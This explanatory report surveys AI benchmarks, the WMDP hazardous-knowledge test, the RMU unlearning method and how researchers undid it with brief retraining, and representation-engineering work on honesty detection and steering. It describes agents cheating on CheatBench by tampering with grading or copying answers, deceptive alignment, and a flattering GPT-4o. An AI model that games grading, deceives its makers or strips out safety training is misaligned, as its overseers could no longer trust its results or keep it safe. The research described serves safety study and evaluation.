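In July 2026 the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that the best automation rate had risen to 16.1%. That figure, for Fable 5, covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, as the Chinese article 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explained. The full set brought it down slightly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these rates:

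| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (at release, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

With 240 projects, the standard error for Fable 5 is about 2.4 points. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could be.

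CAIS also improved the test conditions, so better models explain only part of the rise. The three newest models each had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. CAIS allowed $50 of computing per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. This is a fair test of what agents can do now, since businesses can use the same setup, but it makes it hard to compare the models alone using the 2.5% and 15.8% scores.

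Cost matters too, because an agent that spends $150 on a $200 job saves the client much less than the automation rate suggests. The benchmark therefore also measures "autoflation", the percentage by which the total bill falls if each project goes to whoever can do it acceptably for the least money. If an agent could do a $200 project for $50 but couldn't do a $1,000 one, the bill for both would fall from $1,200 to $1,050. Autoflation would be 12.5%, although the agent had automated half of the projects.

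CAIS also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent so that its overall pass rate on earlier models matched the human one, then had it grade two newer models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people had passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Judging is difficult partly because checking the work takes the same skills as doing it. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made by an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the model in the right program to notice. CAIS has therefore had to use human judges for this kind of work, although it advises avoiding them.

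The benchmark leaves a lot of remote work untested because it excludes jobs that involve talking to clients or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on it to accompany real usefulness. But they note that its tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

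### A score for general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, so people arguing about whether it is close may mean different things. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and about thirty coauthors, including Yoshua Bengio and Eric Schmidt, proposed defining it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They turned this definition into a score from 0% to 100%.

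The structure comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from decades of human test results. People who do well on one memory task tend to do well on others, for example, so the theory groups such tasks into broad abilities. Hendrycks and his coauthors adapted ten of them, each worth 10%:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
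- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it did not retain what it learned between sessions.

Most of the criticism concerns that zero. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) calls the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to the equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed would earn 9 points toward AGI even if it could not retain anything new, and Reynolds doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent.

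Changing the weights would not help much. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shrank to fit, GPT-5 would fall only from 57% to 51%. The choice of an ordinary average matters more, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues, because it lets strength in one ability make up for a total lack of another. The alternative is a family of averages. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the ten scores, then

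*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* gets smaller, low scores drag the result down more, and once *p* reaches 0, a single zero makes the whole score zero. Combining the results over a range of values of *p* gives GPT-5 about 24%. The distance to AGI depends on how far one thinks strengths can compensate for gaps, which no test result can settle, so neither 57% nor 24% is the true figure.

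The ordinary average is at least easy to quote. Hendrycks's guide calls it "a very bad idea" to resist averaging across categories, because a single number makes people much more likely to use a benchmark. The framework also has a strength that doesn't depend on how scores are averaged. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that psychologists fixed the list of abilities in advance, so a developer can't reach AGI by picking the tests its model happens to pass. The same paper criticizes the definition for not specifying whether a system must use these abilities on its own initiative or only when prompted.

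### Who uses the benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety released CheatBench, its newest benchmark, in September 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat when honest work is difficult. It gives agents hard assignments in ten categories, including mathematics, coding and visual tasks, along with an opportunity to find hidden answers, copy another agent's submission or tamper with the grading. CheatBench is the plainest example of how a benchmark is meant to influence developers, since a developer that wants a better score has to make its agents cheat less.

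Developers do use the older capability tests. Anthropic included Humanity's Last Exam in the results table for its launch of Fable 5, and AI Stats lists scores that OpenAI and Meta reported for their own models. Companies now highlight their results on the exam when they release a model, which is a considerable success for a benchmark less than two years old. This doesn't show that any of them trained a model differently because of the exam. Scores rose quickly, but the same models were improving on most other tests too.

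The exam results have also reached governments. The first update to the International AI Safety Report, which a panel under Bengio prepared for about 30 governments in October 2025, cited Humanity's Last Exam in its account of how fast AI was advancing. A citation in a report for officials is a smaller effect than a law or decision that depends on the exam.

The Remote Labor Index has mostly influenced public argument, and both sides have used it because it measures something that people outside machine learning care about. *Beyond the Hype*, a United Nations University blog post, cited the first results as proof that AI agents were failing at 97% of real remote work. By the summer of 2026, CAIS was using the index to warn about job losses. Its *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* presents the index alongside a tool that estimates how much pay workers in each US state have lost to AI.

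The clearest case of a company tying a decision to a CAIS benchmark involves MASK, the honesty test from 2025. In August 2025, xAI committed in its risk management framework to deploy a model only if the model lied in fewer than half of the test's cases. The limit is generous, and Grok 4, which xAI had already released, was under it. Hendrycks was also xAI's safety adviser, so the company may have adopted the test on his advice rather than because it was persuaded of the benchmark's merits.

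## Can hazardous knowledge be measured and removed from a model?

In March 2024 CAIS, Scale AI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and about twenty other organizations released a benchmark called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions stand in for hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The aim is a low score, whereas on most benchmarks developers want a high one. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents the test as a way to measure how much of this knowledge a model has and to compare methods for removing it.

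AI companies and governments were already testing models for dangerous capabilities, but mostly in private and on a few narrow scenarios, so outside researchers couldn't use those tests to develop a remedy. However, a public test with questions and answers about making weapons could help someone make them.

### Writing a public test of hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues dealt with this in WMDP by asking about specialized material that falls between textbook facts about biology or computing and working instructions for a weapon. An attacker would probably need to learn this material, but it does little harm by itself. They assumed that a method that removes it from a model will remove the instructions too.

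| Field | Questions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Past bioweapons, research on dangerous viruses, genetic engineering |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Gathering information on targets, analyzing code, finding and using weaknesses |
| Chemistry | 408 | Properties, production and handling of toxic and explosive substances |

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They began with threat models, which describe the stages of an attack, and asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage. They favored knowledge that is mainly useful for attack, because a model that forgot about laboratory safety, for example, would be less useful to defenders. At least two experts from different organizations checked every question. The project cost more than $200,000, or about $55 a question.

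To keep sensitive material out, the organizers asked experts to flag any question that worried them and dropped those questions. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so in those fields two more experts judged whether each question was sensitive. Lawyers then checked the collection against US export controls. The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions private and later used them to test whether the public questions were a good stand-in.

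### How RMU works

Most developers handle hazardous knowledge by training a model to refuse certain requests. The knowledge stays in the model, and a jailbreak can extract it. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model and keeps the rest. If it works, a jailbreak can't extract the removed knowledge.

Li and colleagues introduced an unlearning method called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It was inspired by representation engineering, CAIS's work on reading and changing concepts through a model's activations. RMU trains one copy of the model further and keeps another frozen for comparison. It uses a forget set of biology papers and passages about hacking, and a retain set of Wikipedia articles. Neither set includes the WMDP questions, although the biology papers include the ones the experts used to write those questions.

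A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, a layer receives a list of activations from the layer below and passes a new list to the layer above. RMU works on one fairly early layer, the seventh in the smallest model that Li and colleagues tested.

1. Before training starts, the program picks a random vector *u*, a list of numbers as long as the layer's list of activations, and scales it to length 1. This vector never changes.
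2. The program runs a hazardous passage through the copy in training and measures how far each token's activations are from a large multiple of *u*:

   forget loss = mean over tokens *t* of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

3. It runs an ordinary passage through both copies and measures how far apart their activations are:

   retain loss = mean over tokens *t* of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

4. It combines the two and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce the total:

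   total loss = forget loss + α · retain loss

*h*(*t*) is the list of activations for token *t* in the copy under training, and *h*₀(*t*) is the same list in the frozen copy. *c* sets how large the target is, and α sets how heavily changes in activations on ordinary text count. The double bars with a 2 mean the sum of the squared differences between two lists. The program changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two below it. It alternates between biology and cybersecurity texts.

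Suppose the layer had two activations instead of several thousand, with *u* = (0.6, 0.8) and *c* = 10. The target is then (6, 8). A hazardous token with activations (1, 2) has a forget loss of 25 + 36 = 61, and training reduces this loss by moving the activations of every token in the hazardous passage toward (6, 8). An ordinary token with activations (2, 1) in the frozen copy and (2.1, 1) in the copy being trained has a retain loss of only 0.01. But α is 1,200 for the smallest model, so even this small change adds 12 to the total loss.

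The later layers are unchanged. They were trained on ordinary activations, but on a hazardous passage they now receive nearly the same large, meaningless pattern for every token. This pattern doesn't distinguish one question from another, so the model guesses or produces gibberish. On ordinary text, the later layers receive almost the same input as before, and the answers hardly change. The three updated layers can produce both results by detecting the topic, which is probably why the effect extends to questions that aren't in the forget set.

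An earlier version of the method pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues found that the direction made no difference and that the method worked by making the activations very large. RMU therefore disrupts the model's later layers when certain topics come up, rather than giving the model a novice's understanding of them.

### What RMU did to the scores

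Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general capabilities. The table gives each score before and after RMU. Guessing earns 25% on WMDP and MMLU, and MT-Bench rates a model's conversation out of 10.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
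|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The scores for hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to chance, while MMLU scores fell by one or two points. Older unlearning methods did far worse on Zephyr. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, only lowered the score to 43.8%, and the model's conversation score dropped to 1.43.

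Unlearning caused large losses in virology and computer security that barely show in the MMLU average, because they are only two of its 57 subjects. Yi's virology score fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, slightly below chance, and its computer security score fell from 84% to 46%. Its college biology score fell only from 88.9% to 84.0%. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, so the model would no longer be a useful virology tutor for a medical student. Li and colleagues suggested that companies offer the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved virologists and security professionals. Companies would then have to check who their customers are and what they want the model for.

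### Is the knowledge gone or only hidden?

The 2021 problem list had already raised this question. Li and colleagues ran several checks on RMU, with mixed results.

Zephyr's accuracy on the 122 private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand in for more sensitive ones, at least in the same multiple-choice format. Li and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers meant to read the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did little better than chance, and the team took this as a sign that RMU did more than superficially hide the information. They also tried an automated jailbreak on two prompts. It overcame the original Yi model's refusals in under 50 search steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500.

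The probes are weaker evidence than they look because they read the activations that RMU overwrites, where they are bound to find little. The facts could still be in the weights, most of which RMU does not change. Li and colleagues acknowledged that "RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it." After applying an early version of RMU to a model, they retrained it on hacking text, and its cybersecurity score recovered. They concluded that RMU did not reduce the risk from open-weight models and limited their main claim to models that a company runs on its own servers.

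Retraining on hacking text might have taught the model those facts again. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) ruled this out for biology in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They tested the unlearned Zephyr that CAIS had published, which scored 29.9% on WMDP biology, compared with 64.4% for the original. Brief retraining on ten harmless examples raised the score to 61.6%. Ten such examples can't teach a model that much about dangerous viruses, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Another technique restored the score to 64.7% without changing any weights. The researchers also trained a version of Zephyr to refuse the hazardous questions, as companies usually do, and the same retraining brought its score back to 57.0%. By this measure, RMU was no harder to undo than ordinary refusal training.

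Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, defined what it would mean for a fact to be gone. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it had started in 1949 and that the training text gave that date instead. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights afterward should be the same in both cases, apart from random variation. In symbols,

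*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

where θ is the trained weights, *U* is the unlearning procedure and *Y* is the true answer. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test to approximate it. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events, and had a model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and asked it about the rest. If it could answer those too, the information had still been in the model after unlearning.

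With RMU and two other methods, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If the original got 70% of the remaining questions right, for example, the unlearned model got at least 61.6%. Guessing gives 25%, so the unlearned model would have recovered about four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing. As a control, Deeb and Roger trained a model on some randomly generated birthdays and tested it on others it had never seen. It got no more than 31.2% right, so retraining on some facts does little to help a model guess unrelated ones.

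Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the dates. Unlearning partly succeeded only when they had added the invented birthdays to a model by fine-tuning. Two of the methods then removed most of the birthdays, but RMU did not. Tests that use facts added by fine-tuning can therefore make an unlearning method look more effective than it would be on facts from the original training.

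Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require complete removal if the knowledge is hard enough to reach, which is the best remaining argument for RMU. A company that hosts a model controls its weights, so it can apply RMU again after customers fine-tune the model, as Li and colleagues point out. In that setting, RMU may be a useful extra obstacle to jailbreaks. But once a company publishes the weights, anyone can undo RMU with very little effort. CAIS researchers later worked on training models to resist this kind of tampering.

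WMDP and RMU remain standard points of comparison. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a new method that gets lower WMDP scores than RMU on two models while keeping slightly more of their general knowledge. A lower score straight after unlearning is encouraging for hosted models, but RMU's scores also started low and rose when other researchers retrained the models.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

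Developers can also remove hazardous text from the data before training a model. Li and colleagues considered this in 2024 but noted that someone could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford measured how much fine-tuning that would take.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. To make the filter, they had a language model list technical terms from the 24,453 biology papers in WMDP's forget set. The strict version of the filter removed documents containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training data. In the last phase of training, a gentler version used a small classifier to put back documents that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as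 training and did not lower general test scores.

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the WMDP biology papers. The models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while defenses added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining the filtered models on Wikipedia articles didn't bring back any hazardous knowledge, whereas retraining on a little harmless text can undo RMU.

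The resistance is still modest in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run a few thousand more. They think attackers would have more trouble getting good training material, since WMDP was expensive to produce. The models were also small and weak, with the unfiltered one scoring only about 50% on WMDP biology, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over to the best current models.

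Filtering doesn't stop a model from using facts supplied in the prompt. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a summary of the relevant paper, which suggests that a filtered model with web search could look up much of what it hadn't learned. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with the same search tool could find the page without the model. Circuit breakers, a CAIS method that disrupts a model's activations when it starts to produce harmful output, stopped models from using the supplied text, but no model resisted the combination of retraining and supplied text. Adding false information about biology to the training data worked no better than filtering alone.

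The main practical difficulty is deciding what to remove. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls data filtering promising, especially for open-weight models, but lists high costs, errors and reduced data quality as drawbacks. It adds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading AI companies already do some basic filtering for safety. It proposes filtering individual tokens, because a useful document often contains only a few unwanted passages.

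*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that tolerates some labeling mistakes. During training, it steers the unwanted knowledge into a reserved part of the network, which the developer then erases. When some documents were mislabeled, this method removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did. The experiments used small models, including one trained on simple stories in two languages and one trained on Wikipedia.

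*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trains a model normally on filtered text, but every so often adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Medical knowledge was a test case, and few developers would want to remove all of it. It is much harder to suppress a small part of virology and leave the rest of medicine intact, as RMU's side effects showed.

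A government could use the same tools to keep political facts out of a model. *Position* (2026) raises this objection and notes that a simple keyword filter can remove information about particular historical events, while filters that use a trained model can remove whole viewpoints. Durable filtering makes this worse because users would struggle to restore what a censor had removed.

### What does a WMDP score say about real danger?

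Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. The findings on RMU show that even a low score can be misleading if someone can retrain the model.

A high score can also overstate a model's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions. They therefore used only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't answer from the options alone, along with a version of the test that doesn't show the options. A fluent model that had only lost the facts could still beat RMU's scores of 31% to 34% by choosing the longest answer. This suggests that RMU damaged the models' ability to process the questions at all, which fits the way the method works.

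*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that raters judged 20 of the 128 cybersecurity questions they checked to be harmless, including "Which of the following is used to compress files?" The model in that experiment initially scored 58%. If it had lost all the dangerous knowledge but done as well as before on the harmless questions, it would still have scored about 30%.

In 2025, CAIS worked with SecureBio and researchers at MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC on a test of more practical knowledge, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its questions are about troubleshooting laboratory procedures, which people mostly learn by doing experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. Many of them require the model to interpret an image.

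TIME reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* concluded that AI had apparently surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge. But a written test doesn't measure manual skill, and a virologist at work can look things up, consult colleagues and repeat the experiment.

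Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviews biosecurity tests and asks how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk. One way to narrow that gap is to test people who have a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much a model improved the results of ten people from nonscientific backgrounds on written tests, including the VCT.

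*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with language models or with only the internet. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Models of that period had already beaten virologists on the VCT, so a high score on that test doesn't mean that a beginner with the model can do the laboratory work.

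The trial had too few successes to rule out that the models helped. Its results are compatible with anything from a success rate about a quarter as high with the models to one 2.6 times as high. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the others. None of the other tasks showed a clear difference. The models tested are also more than a year old.

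Current models still do very well on biology tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on December 2, found OpenAI's newest flagship highly capable on SecureBio's biology benchmarks, but not clearly more capable than earlier models. OpenAI restricts access to this knowledge by training the model to refuse and by running separate classifiers that screen for dangerous biology. With the classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in one of SecureBio's misuse tests. OpenAI changed the model after SecureBio reported this, and the new version refused every request in that test.

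## What is representation engineering, and how well does it work?

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) describes ways to find concepts such as honesty in a model's activations, and to change the model's behavior by altering those activations. RMU, the 2024 unlearning method, grew out of this broader idea.

Zou and colleagues call their approach top-down because it starts with a concept and looks for a pattern across a whole layer of a neural network. Researchers who study the inside of these networks often work from the bottom up, identifying individual neurons and tracing the connections between them. Zou and colleagues compare this difference to a split in neuroscience, where one school explains thinking through connections between particular neurons and another through patterns of activity in large groups of them.

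The working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's activations. A layer with 4,096 activations represents each token as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. If points for honest text tend to be further in one direction than points for dishonest text, a researcher can measure honesty by how far a point is in that direction, and can try to change the model's honesty by moving the point.

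Parts of representation engineering already existed. Researchers had trained simple classifiers, called probes, on activations since at least 2016, and earlier in 2023 Alex Turner and others had steered models by adding vectors to their activations. CAIS and its collaborators gave reading and controlling activations a single name, improved some of the methods and tried them on many safety problems. The name caught on and appears in the titles of two 2025 surveys of the field, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* and *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*.

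### Reading a concept

Zou and colleagues call their reading procedure linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scans. For honesty it goes like this:

1. Take a set of true statements and put each one into two prompts. One asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other asks for a dishonest person.
2. Run both versions through the model and record one layer's activations at the same token in each.
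3. Subtract the dishonest version from the honest one and scale the difference to length 1. The statement is the same in both, so most of what remains should come from the instruction. Reverse the sign of every second difference.
4. Apply principal component analysis, the technique that "Safetywashing" used on benchmark scores, to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This is the reading vector, *v*.
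5. To score a token in new text, multiply its activations *h* by the matching entries of *v* and add up the results: score = *h* · *v*.

Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. Here is an invented example with four statements and a layer of only two activations.

| Statement | Honest prompt | Dishonest prompt | Difference | Scaled to length 1 | With every second one reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
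| 1 | (5, 6) | (2, 2) | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (6, 4) | (2, 1) | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| 3 | (7, 5) | (3, 2) | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| 4 | (4, 7) | (1, 3) | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) |

The main direction in the last column is *v* = (0.71, 0.71), which accounts for 98% of the variation. The honest versions score between 7.1 and 8.5 on it, and the dishonest ones between 2.1 and 3.5. A new token with activations (2, 3) scores 3.5, so it looks dishonest.

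The reversal in step 3 matters because principal component analysis subtracts the average before measuring variation. Without the reversal, the average difference would be (0.7, 0.7), which is what the researcher wants to find. The analysis would subtract it and return (0.71, −0.71), a direction at right angles to honesty.

The analysis does not show which end of the line represents honesty, since (−0.71, −0.71) would fit equally well. Zou and colleagues call the method unsupervised because it finds the direction without labels, but they use a few labeled examples to choose the sign and the best layer.

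For a concept such as happiness, Zou and colleagues instead ask the model how much happiness there is in a series of scenarios, then pair the scenarios at random and subtract one's activations from the other's. This is riskier because the two scenarios in a pair may differ in many other ways. The researchers warn that with few examples, the main direction sometimes captures a superficial feature.

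### Changing a concept

The simplest way to control a model is to add a multiple of the reading vector while the model is running:

*h*′ = *h* + *c* · *v*

With *c* = 4, the dishonest-looking token at (2, 3) moves to about (4.8, 5.8), and its score rises from 3.5 to 7.5. The later layers then process the altered numbers as usual. A researcher can also remove the concept by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *v*. This moves the original (2, 3) to (−0.5, 0.5) and lowers the score to zero. If the model then gets worse at tasks that need the concept, that is evidence it was using this direction.

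A reading vector shifts the model's activations the same way for every input, while a contrast vector is computed separately for each one. The program runs the model on a question once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, and uses the difference between the two sets of activations as the shift. It does this one layer at a time, because changing an early layer alters all the later ones. The extra runs more than triple the computation needed for each answer.

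The cheaper alternative is to train the effect in. Zou and colleagues fine-tune the model so that its activations on an ordinary prompt approach a target:

target = *h*₀ + α · (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

where *h*₀ is the original model's activations on that prompt, and *h*₊ and *h*₋ are its activations with the truthful and untruthful instructions. They set α to 5. The training is low-rank, which means that it expresses the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has almost 17 million entries, but a change of rank 8, which they used, takes only 65,536 numbers. Developers can merge the change into the weights afterward, so the finished model costs no more to run.

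### The honesty results of 2023

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the standard version, a model's answer is whichever listed option it assigns the highest probability. The table shows the accuracy of two sizes of Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023.

| Method | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0% | 35.9% |
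| Activation addition (a version of Turner's method) | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The larger model's gain of 18.1 points was the best result on TruthfulQA at the time. Ren and colleagues later showed that TruthfulQA scores usually rise with general capabilities, but contrast vectors don't change the model's weights, so this gain cannot come from new knowledge. The fine-tuned model also improved on ordinary question-answering tests, which suggests that its general capabilities rose slightly, a side effect CAIS tries to avoid.

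Zou and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from reading the activations than from changing them. The largest Llama 2 model scored 29.9% on the standard test, but 69.8% when they used a truthfulness direction to pick the answers. They took most of this gap as evidence that the model was dishonest, in the sense that it knew the right answer and gave another. But when they asked the same model to rate how truthful each answer was, it scored 59.2%. Much of the gap therefore probably arises because the standard scoring rewards familiar phrasing, rather than because the model was hiding what it knew.

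The researchers also built a lie detector by adding up scores from the middle 20 layers. The underlying direction distinguished honest from dishonest instructions on new statements more than 90% of the time. Results on longer stories were harder to interpret. The detector reacted when a model, playing a student with a D−, claimed to have a B+, but it also reacted to phrases that merely discussed what a lie would achieve. A similar detector for immorality reacted to the words "use the gun" in a harmless passage. These directions evidently respond to the topic as well as the intention.

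Zou and colleagues nevertheless say that their work gives researchers "traction on deceptive alignment", the danger that an AI system pretends to share its makers' goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. That was a big claim to base on models told to play a liar, because a system with a real reason to deceive might not represent its deception in the same way. They did foresee that optimism about this work might lead developers and governments to worry less about deception and race harder.

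### The dispute with mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the main bottom-up approach. Its researchers try to reverse-engineer a network into parts with identifiable functions, much as a programmer might work out what an unfamiliar program does. In 2023, Zou and colleagues thought some of this approach was misguided in principle, but they still wanted both bottom-up and top-down research, with the two meeting somewhere in the middle.

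By May 2025, Hendrycks wanted much less work on mechanistic interpretability. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) responded to an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Amodei also wanted interpretability for reasons beyond safety. Some decisions legally require an explanation, and AI models have found patterns in DNA and proteins that biologists cannot yet interpret.

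The essay, published in AI Frontiers, argues that a large neural network is too complex for a short explanation. Like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule, the network has a huge number of weakly connected parts, and its weights fill terabytes. If a paragraph could explain the model, it would not have needed to be so large. An explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly everything, including the unusual cases in which accidents tend to happen.

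Hendrycks and Hiscott then review the field's record. In one 2020 test, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences. A DeepMind team spent months finding the components that one 70-billion-weight model used for a single task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

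Hendrycks and Hiscott's most recent example is the sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Researchers hope that each feature matches one concept. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025 after disappointing results. In the newsletter version of their essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that DeepMind was cutting back on mechanistic interpretability as a whole, which they corrected in the website version. They concluded that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources and that strategists should assume it will fail.

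In a forum post, *SAE vs. RepE*, the writer asked why the two approaches couldn't both be useful, and pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which researchers replaced a model's "Texas" features with "China" features and changed its answer accordingly. One commenter, although they still favored the research, objected that the researchers had multiplied the Texas features by −2, when multiplying them by 0 should have been enough if the features had separated the concepts cleanly.

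In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and computer scientist, answered similar criticisms without naming the essay. He pointed out that neural networks are closed systems designed by people, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. He also listed cases in which studying a network's internals had led to better networks. On safety, he conceded that he still had no success story to point to. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behavior, and as far as the public knows, no analysis of its internals helped to find or fix it.

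Later reviews support some of the criticism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that the field's explanations are often incomplete and can scale poorly. It adds that finding the mechanism behind a behavior does not guarantee control over the behavior.

The case against mechanistic interpretability is stronger than the case for replacing it with representation engineering. Hendrycks and Hiscott count unlearning among their approach's successes, but other researchers undid RMU's unlearning with ten training examples. Their point about unusual cases also applies to a single honesty vector, which is an even shorter summary of a model than a circuit diagram. The two approaches are also closer than Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest, because a sparse autoencoder's features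 are directions in activation space too. The practical difference is whether a person names the concept in advance or labels features that an algorithm proposes, so the two approaches can be tested against each other.

### How reliable is steering?

Most demonstrations of steering report an average over many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined each input separately in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 on 40 sets of two-option questions, mostly about a model's personality or opinions. Their steering vector was the average difference between activations for the two options.

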